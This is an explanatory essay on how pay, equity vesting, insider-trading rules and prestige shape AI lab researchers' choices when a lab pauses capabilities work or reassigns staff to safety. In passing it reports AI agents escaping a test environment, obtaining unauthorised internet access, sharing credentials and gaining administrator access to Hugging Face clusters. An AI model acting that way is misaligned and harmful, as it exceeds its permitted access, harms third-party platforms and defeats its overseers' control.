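# Incentives that keep AI researchers on capabilities work during a crisis

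## The choice a researcher faces when a lab wants people moved to safety work

Researchers at the leading AI companies have strong reasons to keep making models more capable. The work pays very well, often partly in company stock. Success brings prestige, and many researchers enjoy the problems for their own sake. Those reasons would remain if a company concluded that its models had become dangerous and wanted the same people to work on making them safe. Some might refuse or join a competitor, and a company that expected this might never ask them to switch.

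Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make models do more, or do it faster or more cheaply. The clearest example is a large training run. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was training a model called Astra with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

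Safety work is research and engineering meant to make models behave as intended, and to detect and limit harm when they do not. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an example from the same weeks, a monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions, and pages staff when it finds signs of a serious breach. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

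Capabilities work and safety work draw on overlapping skills. After one of its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI began building new reinforcement learning exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Someone who has spent two years building exercises to improve a model's coding could probably build these too. Hiring from outside would be harder, because the best researchers are in very short supply, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. So a lab that needed safety researchers quickly would look first to its own capabilities teams.

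A lab that wants people moved to safety work might well be in a hurry. In the July breakout, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent shared working credentials for the platform with other agents on July 10, and that by July 12 agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters.

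### Four options and a way to compare them

A capabilities researcher whose lab asks them to move to safety work has four options. They can stay on capabilities work, openly if the lab allows it and quietly if it doesn't. They can also accept reassignment to safety work within the company, move to a rival lab if one offers them capabilities work, or leave the field.

A simple sum helps to compare these:

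value of an option = money + standing + interest + moral term

Money covers salary and equity (shares, or rights to shares, in the employer), minus anything the researcher gives up by leaving early. Standing is the respect of colleagues and the wider field. Interest is how much the researcher wants to do the work for its own sake. The moral term is negative when the work troubles the researcher's conscience and positive when it brings satisfaction.

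The figures in the table are invented and are in units of one year's pay. They describe two researchers who differ only in that one is convinced the danger is real and the other is not. The moral term is always zero for the sceptic.

| Option | Money | Standing | Interest | Moral term, if convinced | Total, if convinced | Total, if sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on capabilities work | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 5 |
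| Accept reassignment | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Join a rival | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Leave the field | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

On these numbers, the convinced researcher accepts reassignment and the sceptic stays on capabilities work. Money doesn't affect the choice between staying and accepting, because the contract is the same either way. If the lab stops capabilities work altogether, the convinced researcher still accepts reassignment, but the sceptic's best remaining option is to move to the rival.

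This sum helps show which term a given event changes, and for which option, but it does not predict what anyone will do. People do not measure salary and conscience in the same units, and some would not act against a moral objection for any amount of money. The terms also depend on other people's choices. A researcher who moves to safety work loses less standing if admired colleagues move too, and a job at a rival looks different if the rival has also stopped.

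### One reassignment, a mass reassignment and a halt

People often use "pause" for three events that put different pressures on staff. An individual reassignment moves one person and leaves the rest of the company as it was. A mass reassignment moves so many people at once that the capabilities programme has to slow down. In a halt, the company decides to stop training more capable models for a time. A lab can halt without reassigning anyone, by leaving staff on smaller experiments or on paid leave. It can also reassign people while its largest training runs continue.

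Owning stock gives researchers little reason to refuse their own reassignment, because a single transfer does not affect the company's value, but much more reason to oppose a mass reassignment. If investors take a mass reassignment or a halt as a sign of lower future profits, every employee who holds shares loses money, including those who refused to move. Concern for professional standing may have the opposite effect. A researcher who moves alone can lose ground to colleagues who stayed. When most of the department moves together, fewer colleagues stay, and the main worry becomes losing ground to researchers at other labs. Interest in the work matters most in a halt, because a researcher who wants to keep training larger models then has to do it elsewhere.

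In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. Smaller training runs continued. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, counted a third pause, because OpenAI had also restricted Astra to more secure computing environments, which left many Astra jobs waiting. OpenAI said that it "redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment" (alignment is the part of safety work concerned with making models behave as intended), but did not say how many. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a shift of "resources" towards safety, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had shifted a lot of computing power.

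Anthropic came closer to a mass reassignment in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". According to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), TechCrunch reported that more than 100 technical staff had moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Smaller-scale research continued. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to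 improve safety*, but a release pause only keeps models from customers and doesn't stop anyone from training them.

Moving more than 100 people is a substantial reassignment, but it is hard to judge how substantial without knowing how many were not moved. Amodei also wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, so the case is evidence about a precaution taken in fairly calm conditions. No lab is publicly known to have moved most of its capabilities researchers during a crisis, so claims about how those researchers would respond are inferred from smaller or milder cases.

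### Three stages of a crisis

How the four options compare depends a good deal on who knows about the danger. In an internal crisis, some staff know of a serious danger and the public does not. In a disputed crisis, the danger is public, but informed people disagree about whether it is real or urgent. In an acknowledged crisis, companies, governments and most researchers openly accept that it is real. A crisis does not have to go through all three stages. A leak can cut the internal stage to a few days, and a dispute can end with most people deciding the alarm was false.

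OpenAI's summer shows how uneven knowledge can be in the internal stage. In late May, a team at the company saw an agent use an improvised message board and gain internet access it should not have had. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know that the message board existed, or how much the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI connected its own models to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20 and said so publicly the next day, about eight weeks after the first observation. For most of that time, even the people who had seen something did not understand what it meant. A researcher in such a company may know one worrying fact without knowing whether colleagues have seen others. If managers ask that researcher to change jobs because of a danger they will not fully describe, the researcher has little information on which to base a decision.

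The argument that followed disclosure is a fair example of the disputed stage. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post from August 2026, collects reactions from people who broadly agreed on what had happened. Some took the breakout as grounds for slowing down. One commentator thought it revealed little about the models' goals, and compared the tests to locking a drinker in a liquor store and then calling him a violent drunk. The post's author initially advocated a pause but became more wary of one after a long exchange with an opponent, who argued that governments would regulate badly and that some developers would cheat. These people would enter different numbers in the table's moral column, even though they had read the same reports.

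By December 2026, two labs were slowing their own training on safety grounds, but this kind of disagreement persisted. The acknowledged stage, as defined here, is still hypothetical.

### The argument that staff could make a pause too costly

Nikola Jurkovic based an argument about companies on these individual choices in *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post written between November 2023 and May 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) The post is about what Jurkovic calls a conditional pause, in which a lab stops because some agreed warning sign has appeared. Such a pause would push many senior people out of their roles and leave others with little to do. The staff who train the most advanced models would be the worst affected, and Jurkovic gives two reasons why a lab would particularly fear losing them.

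Capabilities staff tend to have higher status than colleagues in safety or product teams, and they have often been at the company longer than the product staff. They could therefore rally the rest of the workforce against a decision they disliked, and the OpenAI staff revolt of 2023 showed the industry that a collective threat to leave could work. A researcher who joins a lab that has not paused also brings it inside information and rare skills, so the lab that paused loses a team member and its competitor speeds up.

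A lab that expects such departures therefore has a strong incentive never to pause. Labs that pause anyway would steadily lose people to labs that do not. Jurkovic adds that this would harm everyone else too, because the departing staff would help more companies reach the level of capability that prompted the halt. The threat of resignations is enough to prevent a halt if executives believe it, and then there is no way to find out whether the staff would really have left.

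Jurkovic admits to knowing "approximately nothing" about how the labs govern themselves, and assumes in the post that they had basically no plans for a pause. A commenter replied that Anthropic's published safety policy already committed the company to planning for one. Another commenter doubted that talent would stay scarce, arguing that only a few thousand people have ever had access to the large computing clusters on which researchers learn the trade, and that more would learn if there were demand for them. This commenter also expected AI to take over research work eventually. Losing a researcher would then matter less to a lab, but moving people to safety work would also achieve less.

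The main objection in the thread is more practical. One commenter, who shared Jurkovic's worry, wrote that large companies rarely switch much of their workforce to something new within days or weeks, so labs should plan for it. Someone replied that this is easier than it sounds, because software companies do something similar all the time when they reorganise, moving people between very different teams, sometimes in large numbers. They argued that most of the workforce would barely notice a switch to safety work, since people who maintain servers or clean data do not much mind what the servers or data are used for. Only a "relatively small number of researchers" would need new projects, and the good ones probably have safety ideas that they never had time to pursue.

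OpenAI's history supports this, at least on logistics. Its leaders have declared a "code red" several times, telling employees to drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that early in 2026 the company broke up a seven-person team that promoted its mission, moving the members to other teams. In July it merged safety and research under one vice president. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) places this change in a long series of safety departures and disbanded teams. After a merger like that, reassignment may mean little more than a new project in the same department.

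A lab can easily redraw its organisation chart, but the people on it may not be willing to move. When OpenAI declared a code red in December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, it was asking staff to help the company win, which served the value of their shares and their reputations. An order to slow down could hurt both. Even a reorganisation in the company's commercial interest can lead people to leave. Senior staff left OpenAI as it moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *"Code Red" memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI* (Gülen, 2026). One of them, the research vice president Jerry Tworek, wrote that he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at the company.

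The small number of researchers isn't reassuring either, because they are the people Jurkovic was worried about. According to Curi, competition for talent in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars and gave them enormous leverage over their employers. A plan could fail if it doesn't work for a few dozen leading researchers, even if it goes smoothly for the people who run the servers.

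The assumption about what those researchers want has held up less well. Curi describes them using their leverage in 2026 to press for more caution. By her account, they criticised company strategy in public and pushed OpenAI towards accepting regulation, and more than 1,000 across the industry backed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must put safety first if they want to keep their best people. Where that is true, the fear of resignations becomes a reason to slow down, but it may not be true everywhere. The researchers who speak out are not necessarily the ones whose projects a halt would end, and an employer cannot learn from a petition what the people who did not sign it want.

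OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down, so fear of losing staff was not enough to prevent a short and partial pause. Those pauses were probably easier to accept than the one Jurkovic had in mind, for which the post suggests remedies as large as several years of paid leave. OpenAI's pause also had a business rationale. Joshua Saxe, whom thezvi quotes, called it the act of "a rational microeconomic actor", since a company gains little from training models that keep hacking their way out of their containers. A pause would be harder to accept if customers loved the model and only the safety team thought it dangerous.

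## Company stock and what a crisis does to its value

Researchers at frontier labs receive a large part of their pay in company stock. In a crisis, they could lose money by leaving before the stock vests or by staying while its price falls. The terms of the stock determine how large each loss would be, and insider trading rules can stop the people who know most about a danger from selling before the price falls.

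### How a grant turns into money

A lab that pays in equity promises a new researcher a grant of shares, or of options to buy shares later at a price fixed at the start. The grant becomes the researcher's own over a vesting schedule, which often runs for four years at American technology companies. An employee who leaves before the first vesting date, called the cliff, keeps none of the grant. Anthropic's cliff comes after six months, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left the company in September 2026 and gave an interview for Axios' *Scoop*.

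Suppose a grant of 48,000 shares vests over four years, with a six-month cliff and monthly vesting after that. A researcher who leaves after five months gets nothing, while one who stays for six months gets 6,000 shares and then 1,000 more each month. Someone who resigns after 20 months normally keeps 20,000 shares and loses the other 28,000. Labs often make further grants, so even a researcher who has been there for years may have a lot of unvested stock.

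Vested shares in a private company don't trade on an open market, so employees who want to sell depend on tender offers, which are organised sales to investors or to the company itself. Between these sales, employees may owe tax on stock they can't sell, as Wilson notes in *AI liquidity* (2026), an article for personnel managers.

When the company lists on a stock exchange, anyone can buy its shares, but a lock-up temporarily stops insiders, including most employees, from selling theirs. Many lock-ups last about six months, and some release the shares in stages. Even after the shares are released, the company's own trading rules limit when employees can sell them.

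### What staff at OpenAI and Anthropic hold

In 2025, OpenAI's British subsidiary employed 110 people on average and awarded them about £168 million in stock, or roughly £1.5 million each, according to accounts that the Chinese finance portal 东方财富网 reported on in *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026). Salaries averaged about £794,000, so stock made up nearly two thirds of average pay. These figures cover a small part of OpenAI's workforce and include sales and policy staff as well as researchers. The biggest packages go mainly to leading researchers who work on frontier models.

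OpenAI is still private, but its staff have had many chances to sell their shares. Wilson, citing The Information, reports that employees received more than $9 billion from at least eight share sales in the five years to June 2026. According to Rahmoune (2026), in *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*, the company offered in August to buy another $7 billion of shares from current and former employees. Anthropic, a younger company, held its first buyback in May 2025 and arranged another sale early in 2026.

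Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83 a share. Nine days earlier, its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus, had estimated a price of $70 to $78. The company sold about 980 million shares and raised roughly $81 billion, the largest stock market listing on record, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

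Employees held about 1.8 billion options, which let them buy shares for $2.91 on average, and more than 1.1 billion other stock awards. These figures come from the company's filing, as reported in Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). The estimates below of how much the value of the staff's holdings moved with the share price are based on them. The estimates subtract what employees must pay to use their options and treat the other awards as full shares. The later share prices come from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

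| Date in 2026 | Share price | Estimated value of staff holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $235 billion |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | $277 billion |
| November 20, close | $88.30 | $251 billion |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | $232 billion |
| December 4, close | $91.88 | $261 billion |

Between November 19 and November 24, the total fell by about $44 billion, or more than $8 million for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees. Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (2026) estimates that the average employee's holding was worth about $44 million at the offer price. The average is misleading, though. Cameron relays an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, which would leave roughly 2,500 with less.

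Most of this wealth is still under lock-up. Fore explains that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. More than half of their stock will still be locked up after that.

The prospectus lists more dates for insiders as a whole. By MarketWatch's count, directors, officers, and current and former staff could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Batches of 303 million to 353 million shares leave lock-up on December 15, January 5, January 19 and February 2, and about 1.7 billion more follow shortly after the annual results. These later batches include stock that belongs to Anthropic's business partners, so they don't show how much staff can sell on each date. But a danger discovered inside the company in January 2027 would emerge just before many employees get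 their biggest chance so far to sell.

### Does stock reward product success?

Stock gives most individual researchers only a very weak incentive to do capabilities work, even though better models bring in more revenue and raise the share price. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, so an average holding of $44 million was about 0.003% of the company. If a researcher with that holding did extra work that added $10 million to the company's value, their stock would gain about $300. It would gain the same amount if a colleague did the work. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because each person can share in the result without contributing to it.

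In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (2005), Paul Oyer and Scott Schaefer used data on option grants to middle managers to calculate whether grants of that size made sense as a way to encourage effort, attract a certain kind of employee, or keep people from leaving. They rejected the incentive explanation, that options encourage effort, and found the other two consistent with the data.

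The attraction explanation is that stock appeals most to people who are optimistic about the company, so a firm that pays in stock ends up with more of them. At a frontier lab, this could produce a workforce that believed in the company's products before owning any shares. These employees might be slower to accept that the products had become dangerous, although Oyer and Schaefer did not study this.

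Oyer's explanation of how stock helps firms retain employees, in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* (2004), is useful for thinking about a crisis. In Oyer's model, repeatedly renegotiating pay is costly, and employees' outside offers rise and fall with the firm's own fortunes. When the industry booms, competitors bid more for staff, but the staff's unvested stock also gains value, so their pay keeps up with the market without renegotiation.

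Using unvested stock to keep researchers depends on the lab's stock price and rivals' offers rising and falling together. If a danger hits every lab, both may drop, and researchers have no new reason to leave. If only one lab halts, its stock may drop while rivals' offers stay the same, so the stock would be worth less just when the lab needs it to keep people. This is a prediction from Oyer's model, and nobody has observed it in a halt at a frontier lab.

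However, Yael Hochberg and Laura Lindsey, in *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance* (2010), found that firms performed better after giving non-executive employees stronger option incentives. The effect was concentrated in firms with fewer employees and more growth opportunities per employee, which describes a young AI lab fairly well. This may be because employees who all own stock watch and help one another. A few leading researchers may also be exceptions to the free-rider calculation. If a researcher's idea adds 1% to the value of a $1.5 trillion company, it creates $15 billion, and a researcher who owns just 0.01% of the company gains $1.5 million.

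However, managers don't seem to rely on stock to direct employees' work. OpenAI's employees hold valuable equity, yet the company still wants to steer them towards short-term revenue before it lists, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). If managers can direct staff to work on revenue, they can presumably direct them to work on safety too, and the stock would do little to stop a researcher from complying.

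### What staying, moving and quitting are worth

Stock grants normally keep vesting as long as the employee stays at the company, whatever their job. A researcher who moves from capabilities to safety work therefore keeps the same grant and vesting schedule, while one who quits loses the unvested shares. A halt to capabilities work doesn't change anyone's vesting schedule, but it may lower the value of all employees' shares, vested and unvested.

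An example with invented figures shows how much these differences could matter. Suppose that, at the pre-crisis share price, a researcher has $2 million of vested stock still under lock-up and $6 million that will vest evenly over the next three years. Suppose also that the price stays the same in an internal crisis, while the danger is secret, but falls by 25% when the danger is public but disputed and by 60% when it is widely acknowledged. If the lab halts, the total fall is 30% in the internal crisis, 50% in the disputed one and 60% in the acknowledged one, where the halt adds nothing because investors would already expect it.

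The table gives the value of the researcher's stock in millions of dollars, before tax and excluding salary and new grants. In each case, the researcher either quits immediately or stays for the full three years.

| Choice or event | Internal crisis | Disputed crisis | Acknowledged crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on capabilities work | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Accept reassignment | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
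| Quit | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Remain at the lab during a halt | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Quit during a halt | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A researcher's stock is worth the same at every stage whether they stay on capabilities work or accept reassignment to safety. Over a longer period, though, a lab might give smaller new grants to people it considers less important to its business. A researcher who expects that has some financial reason to avoid safety work, but smaller new grants wouldn't affect the stock they already hold.

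Quitting costs the researcher $6 million in an internal crisis but only $2.4 million in an acknowledged one. On these assumptions, stock gives researchers the strongest financial reason to stay while the danger is secret. A halt costs the researcher $2.4 million in an internal crisis and nothing in an acknowledged one. An employee who cared only about money would therefore object most strongly to an early halt, when few outsiders understood the reason for it.

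A researcher can also choose when to quit, which the table doesn't show. At the original price, leaving a year later would cost $4 million instead of $6 million, because the researcher receives another $500,000 in stock each quarter. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) studied companies that gave options to large parts of their workforce and found that the options mostly delayed departures. Fewer employees left in the years after a big grant, but departures rose in the third year by about as much as they had fallen before. If a crisis lasts months, a delay like that might be enough to keep researchers at the lab until it ends.

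### How much would a halt hurt the share price?

The assumed falls in price are the weakest part of the example, though there are good reasons to expect a large fall. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that its core plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A halt would slow the plan while Anthropic still had to pay many of those bills. Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor whom Cameron interviewed, said the company must grow into a valuation "that assumes it wins at absolutely everything".

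But a halt in training doesn't stop a lab from selling the models it already has. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's account, so it could afford to wait for some time. A joint halt might hurt even less, because no lab would fall behind and each would save money on training. Anthropic seems to see a big difference between acting alone and acting jointly. On Mowshowitz's reading, it offers in its prospectus to accept outside evaluators on its own, but treats any wider slowdown as something the whole industry would have to do together.

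The delay to pretraining that Anthropic announced in November is hard to use as a test of how a crisis affects stock value, because it came in the same month as the listing. Stan reports that American stock indexes were at seven-month lows on the first day of trading because investors were worried about AI in general. We can't tell from the share price alone how much of its movement came from the delay.

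Shareholders may also want a halt for selfish reasons. In the example's internal crisis, the researcher's stock is worth $8 million if the lab carries on and $5.6 million if it halts. If they think there is a 40% chance that carrying on will make the stock worthless, its expected value is $4.8 million, less than under a halt. The break-even point is 30%. However, other labs may carry on after one lab halts. If their models leave a 20% chance of the same disaster, the expected value under a halt drops to just under $4.5 million, and carrying on looks better again. A joint halt that removed this risk would restore the full $5.6 million.

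How much employees' preferences matter depends on who has the power to decide. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects most of the board. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters, according to Anthropic's draft prospectus, and employees have a special class of stock that carries votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees, who hold a great deal of stock, can overrule the Trust if they act together.

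The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their personal reason to protect the stock price. They would still keep around $4 billion each, based on Fore's estimate that each is worth $19.9 billion.

### Why the best-informed staff may be unable to sell

In an internal crisis, a researcher who knows about the danger has a reason to sell company stock before anyone else finds out. American law forbids people from trading a company's shares on the basis of material information that the public does not have. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a discovery that could lead a frontier lab to halt would almost certainly qualify.

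The end of a lock-up does not lift this restriction. Cooley's *shares eligible for future sale*, a law firm's model text for a prospectus, says that the company's insider trading policy still applies to sales after listing. Public companies commonly let most employees trade only during a window of a few weeks after each earnings report. They can also close the window for particular people who learn something sensitive, though colleagues who notice may guess that there is a problem. The ban on insider trading covers former employees too if they still know the secret.

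This gives reassignment a hidden cost, because a lab that wants someone to work on a secret danger usually has to tell them what it is, and from then on they may be unable to sell their stock. Suppose the researcher in the example plans to sell the $2 million of vested stock when the lock-up ends, but a manager explains the danger a week earlier. The researcher then has to hold the shares until the danger becomes public, when the price could be 25% or 60% lower, a loss of $500,000 or $1.2 million. Some staff might prefer not to be told, and a considerate manager might put off telling them.

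A preset trading plan is a partial solution. Under the American rule 10b5-1, an employee who has no inside information can fix the dates, amounts and prices of future sales, which can go ahead even if the employee later learns something important. Ordinary employees have to wait 30 days between adopting a plan and making the first sale, and directors and senior officers have to wait longer.

Companies normally use fixed plans for selling stock only for their leaders. In July 2026, Anthropic was considering them for every employee but had not decided, according to a report by The Information relayed in 董's *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*. Spreading out sales would protect the share price, but people familiar with the discussions also connected the idea to Anthropic's open culture. Amodei addresses the staff at length twice a month and often writes frankly on the company's internal chat.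 The more he tells employees, the more of them risk trading on inside information. Universal plans would let Anthropic keep its staff informed with less legal risk to them. A listed lab without such plans might tell fewer people about a danger, and then fewer would understand why they were being asked to move off capabilities work.

Stock trading plans have serious limits in a crisis. A researcher who learns of the danger before adopting a plan is too late to adopt one. Someone who already has a plan cannot speed up its sales, and a plan with a minimum price will stop selling if the shares fall below it. Liz Walsh, a securities lawyer whom 董 quotes, says that employees also lose the freedom to trade when they wish.

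A stock-sale plan already under way can even make secrecy profitable. Suppose the researcher is free to sell $2 million of vested stock, and the plan sells it in ten equal monthly installments. If the danger becomes public immediately and the price falls by 60%, the sales bring in $800,000. If the danger stays secret for five months, they bring in $1.4 million. Each month of secrecy is therefore worth $120,000 to the researcher, who has broken no rule and may never think of it that way.

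A private lab's share price changes only when investors agree a new valuation or the company arranges a sale, so it may be months out of date. Wilson reports that in June 2026 OpenAI was planning a tender offer based on a valuation from March. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July, and the company disclosed its part in the incident before the August share sale. If the breakout had still been secret in August, OpenAI would have been buying shares from its staff at a price it had reason to think was too high. A lab in that position would probably have to cancel the sale or disclose the danger, so an internal crisis could also leave staff at a private lab unable to sell.

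### Does a listing loosen the hold?

Until a company goes public, its employees can hold valuable stock or options but depend on their employer for a chance to sell. Many option plans give former employees only about 90 days to buy their shares, so someone who quits may need a lot of cash for the purchase and the tax, and be unable to raise it by selling the shares. Former employees may also worry that the company will exclude them from later tender offers, although OpenAI included them in August.

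A listing removes much of this dependence once the lock-up ends. Wilson describes tender offers as a way to relieve the frustration of staff who have waited years to sell, and quotes a share dealer who calls them "just a release valve". An open market relieves more of that frustration. At the offer price, 10% of the average Anthropic holding came to $4.4 million before tax, and another 35% would come to about $15.4 million. Someone who has sold that much can afford to give up $6 million of unvested stock more easily than someone who has sold nothing.

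Being able to sell also makes unvested stock more attractive, because shares with a daily market price are easier to value than shares that might be saleable in a few years. So a listing probably gives long-serving employees, who have a lot of vested shares, less reason to stay, and gives recent hires, who have almost none, more reason to stay.

Long-serving staff are also better protected against a fall in price, because many of them hold options with very low purchase prices. At the November 24 closing price, an option with the average purchase price of $2.91 was worth $79. If the shares then fell by 90%, the option would still be worth more than $5, and a million of them would be worth more than $5 million. New employees whose grants were based on the listing price don't have this protection. If Anthropic halted, the strongest financial objections would probably come from people who joined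 in 2026, while long-serving researchers, who have the most influence over their colleagues, could better afford to support the halt.

The lock-up delays this change. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in Cerebras, an AI chip maker, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, hurting employees who kept them. Many employees at a newly listed lab also hold a fortune in shares that they can watch every day but only partly sell. They may be more anxious about a halt than they were when the company was private and the price hardly moved. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, according to Stan, so its staff could soon be in the same position.

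### People who gave up their stock

A few people have given up stock, or been ready to, so they could leave a lab or speak freely about it. Coxon resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI. He had been there four months, and none of his equity would have vested for another two. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

The size of Coxon's grant isn't public, but leaving shortly before a vesting cliff can be very expensive. If an $8 million grant vests evenly over four years with a six-month cliff, someone who leaves after four months gives up the $1 million they would have received two months later. Coxon's first shares would have vested at about the time of the listing.

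He still owned stock in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he was not giving up everything he had. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to race might lead to. So he left because of where he thought the industry was heading, and no manager had asked him to choose between capabilities work and safety work.

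Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI's exit papers required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth, stock worth about $1.7 million according to The New York Times. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested stock, and he kept his.

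Vested stock was evidently less secure than employees had assumed, and a lab could use it to keep former staff quiet as well as to keep current staff from leaving. In an internal crisis, the threat of losing that stock could delay when the public learned of the danger.

Both men were willing to give up far more money than a reassignment would have cost them. A researcher who feels as strongly as they did is unlikely to let stock keep them from moving to safety work at the same company, since the move forfeits nothing. But a lab can't infer from two people how common that feeling is. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and those who shared Coxon's worries but stayed for their next vesting date had no reason to announce it. Axios points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked there for years and had presumably vested their stock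 first. They may have waited for the money or become worried later. A lab could get better evidence from its own records by comparing how many researchers resign just before a large vesting date with how many resign just after.

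## Prestige, credit and publication

A researcher who moves from capabilities to safety work keeps their company stock but may lose standing, which depends on what colleagues have seen them achieve and whether anyone outside the company hears about it.

### How researchers earn standing inside a lab

A leading role in a major model release is probably the most visible achievement at a frontier lab. Some labs also credit contributors by name. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report lists them by the part of the project they worked on, including alignment and testing, so a release can bring credit to safety staff too. But customers and recruiters mostly judge a model by what it can do, and the best result of safety work is often preventing an accident, which is harder to see.

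Control of computing power also matters, because researchers with many chips can test bigger ideas than their colleagues and other people want to join their projects. Safety teams have had trouble getting computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of what it had secured by then to its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get enough. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in 2026 also uses a lot of computing power, but that doesn't give safety researchers chips for their own experiments.

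Promotion is harder to compare, because companies keep rearranging their safety teams. Stan reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged safety with research in July 2026. The merger might help reassigned researchers, who could still be in line for the same senior jobs, or it might leave safety specialists competing for those jobs with people who have led large training runs. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in the same month. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even so, an ambitious researcher might wonder whether a safety team would last until the next round of promotions.

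Researchers can take their reputation among peers to another employer more easily than any other kind of standing. According to Curi, the labs let leading researchers post fairly freely on X about their triumphs, their rivals and the AI race. Some have gained influence by using that freedom to talk about safety and regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Curi thinks a few researchers now shape the safety debate almost as much as the chief executives do.

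Much of that influence comes from how hard these people would be to replace as builders of models, so someone who gives up capabilities work might slowly lose it. Staff are also limited in what they can say. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

### What labs still let researchers publish

Scientists usually build a reputation by publishing, and frontier labs now publish less of their capabilities research. OpenAI's GPT-4 report left out the model's size, architecture and training method. Google DeepMind, which had a stronger academic tradition, tightened its publication rules later. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

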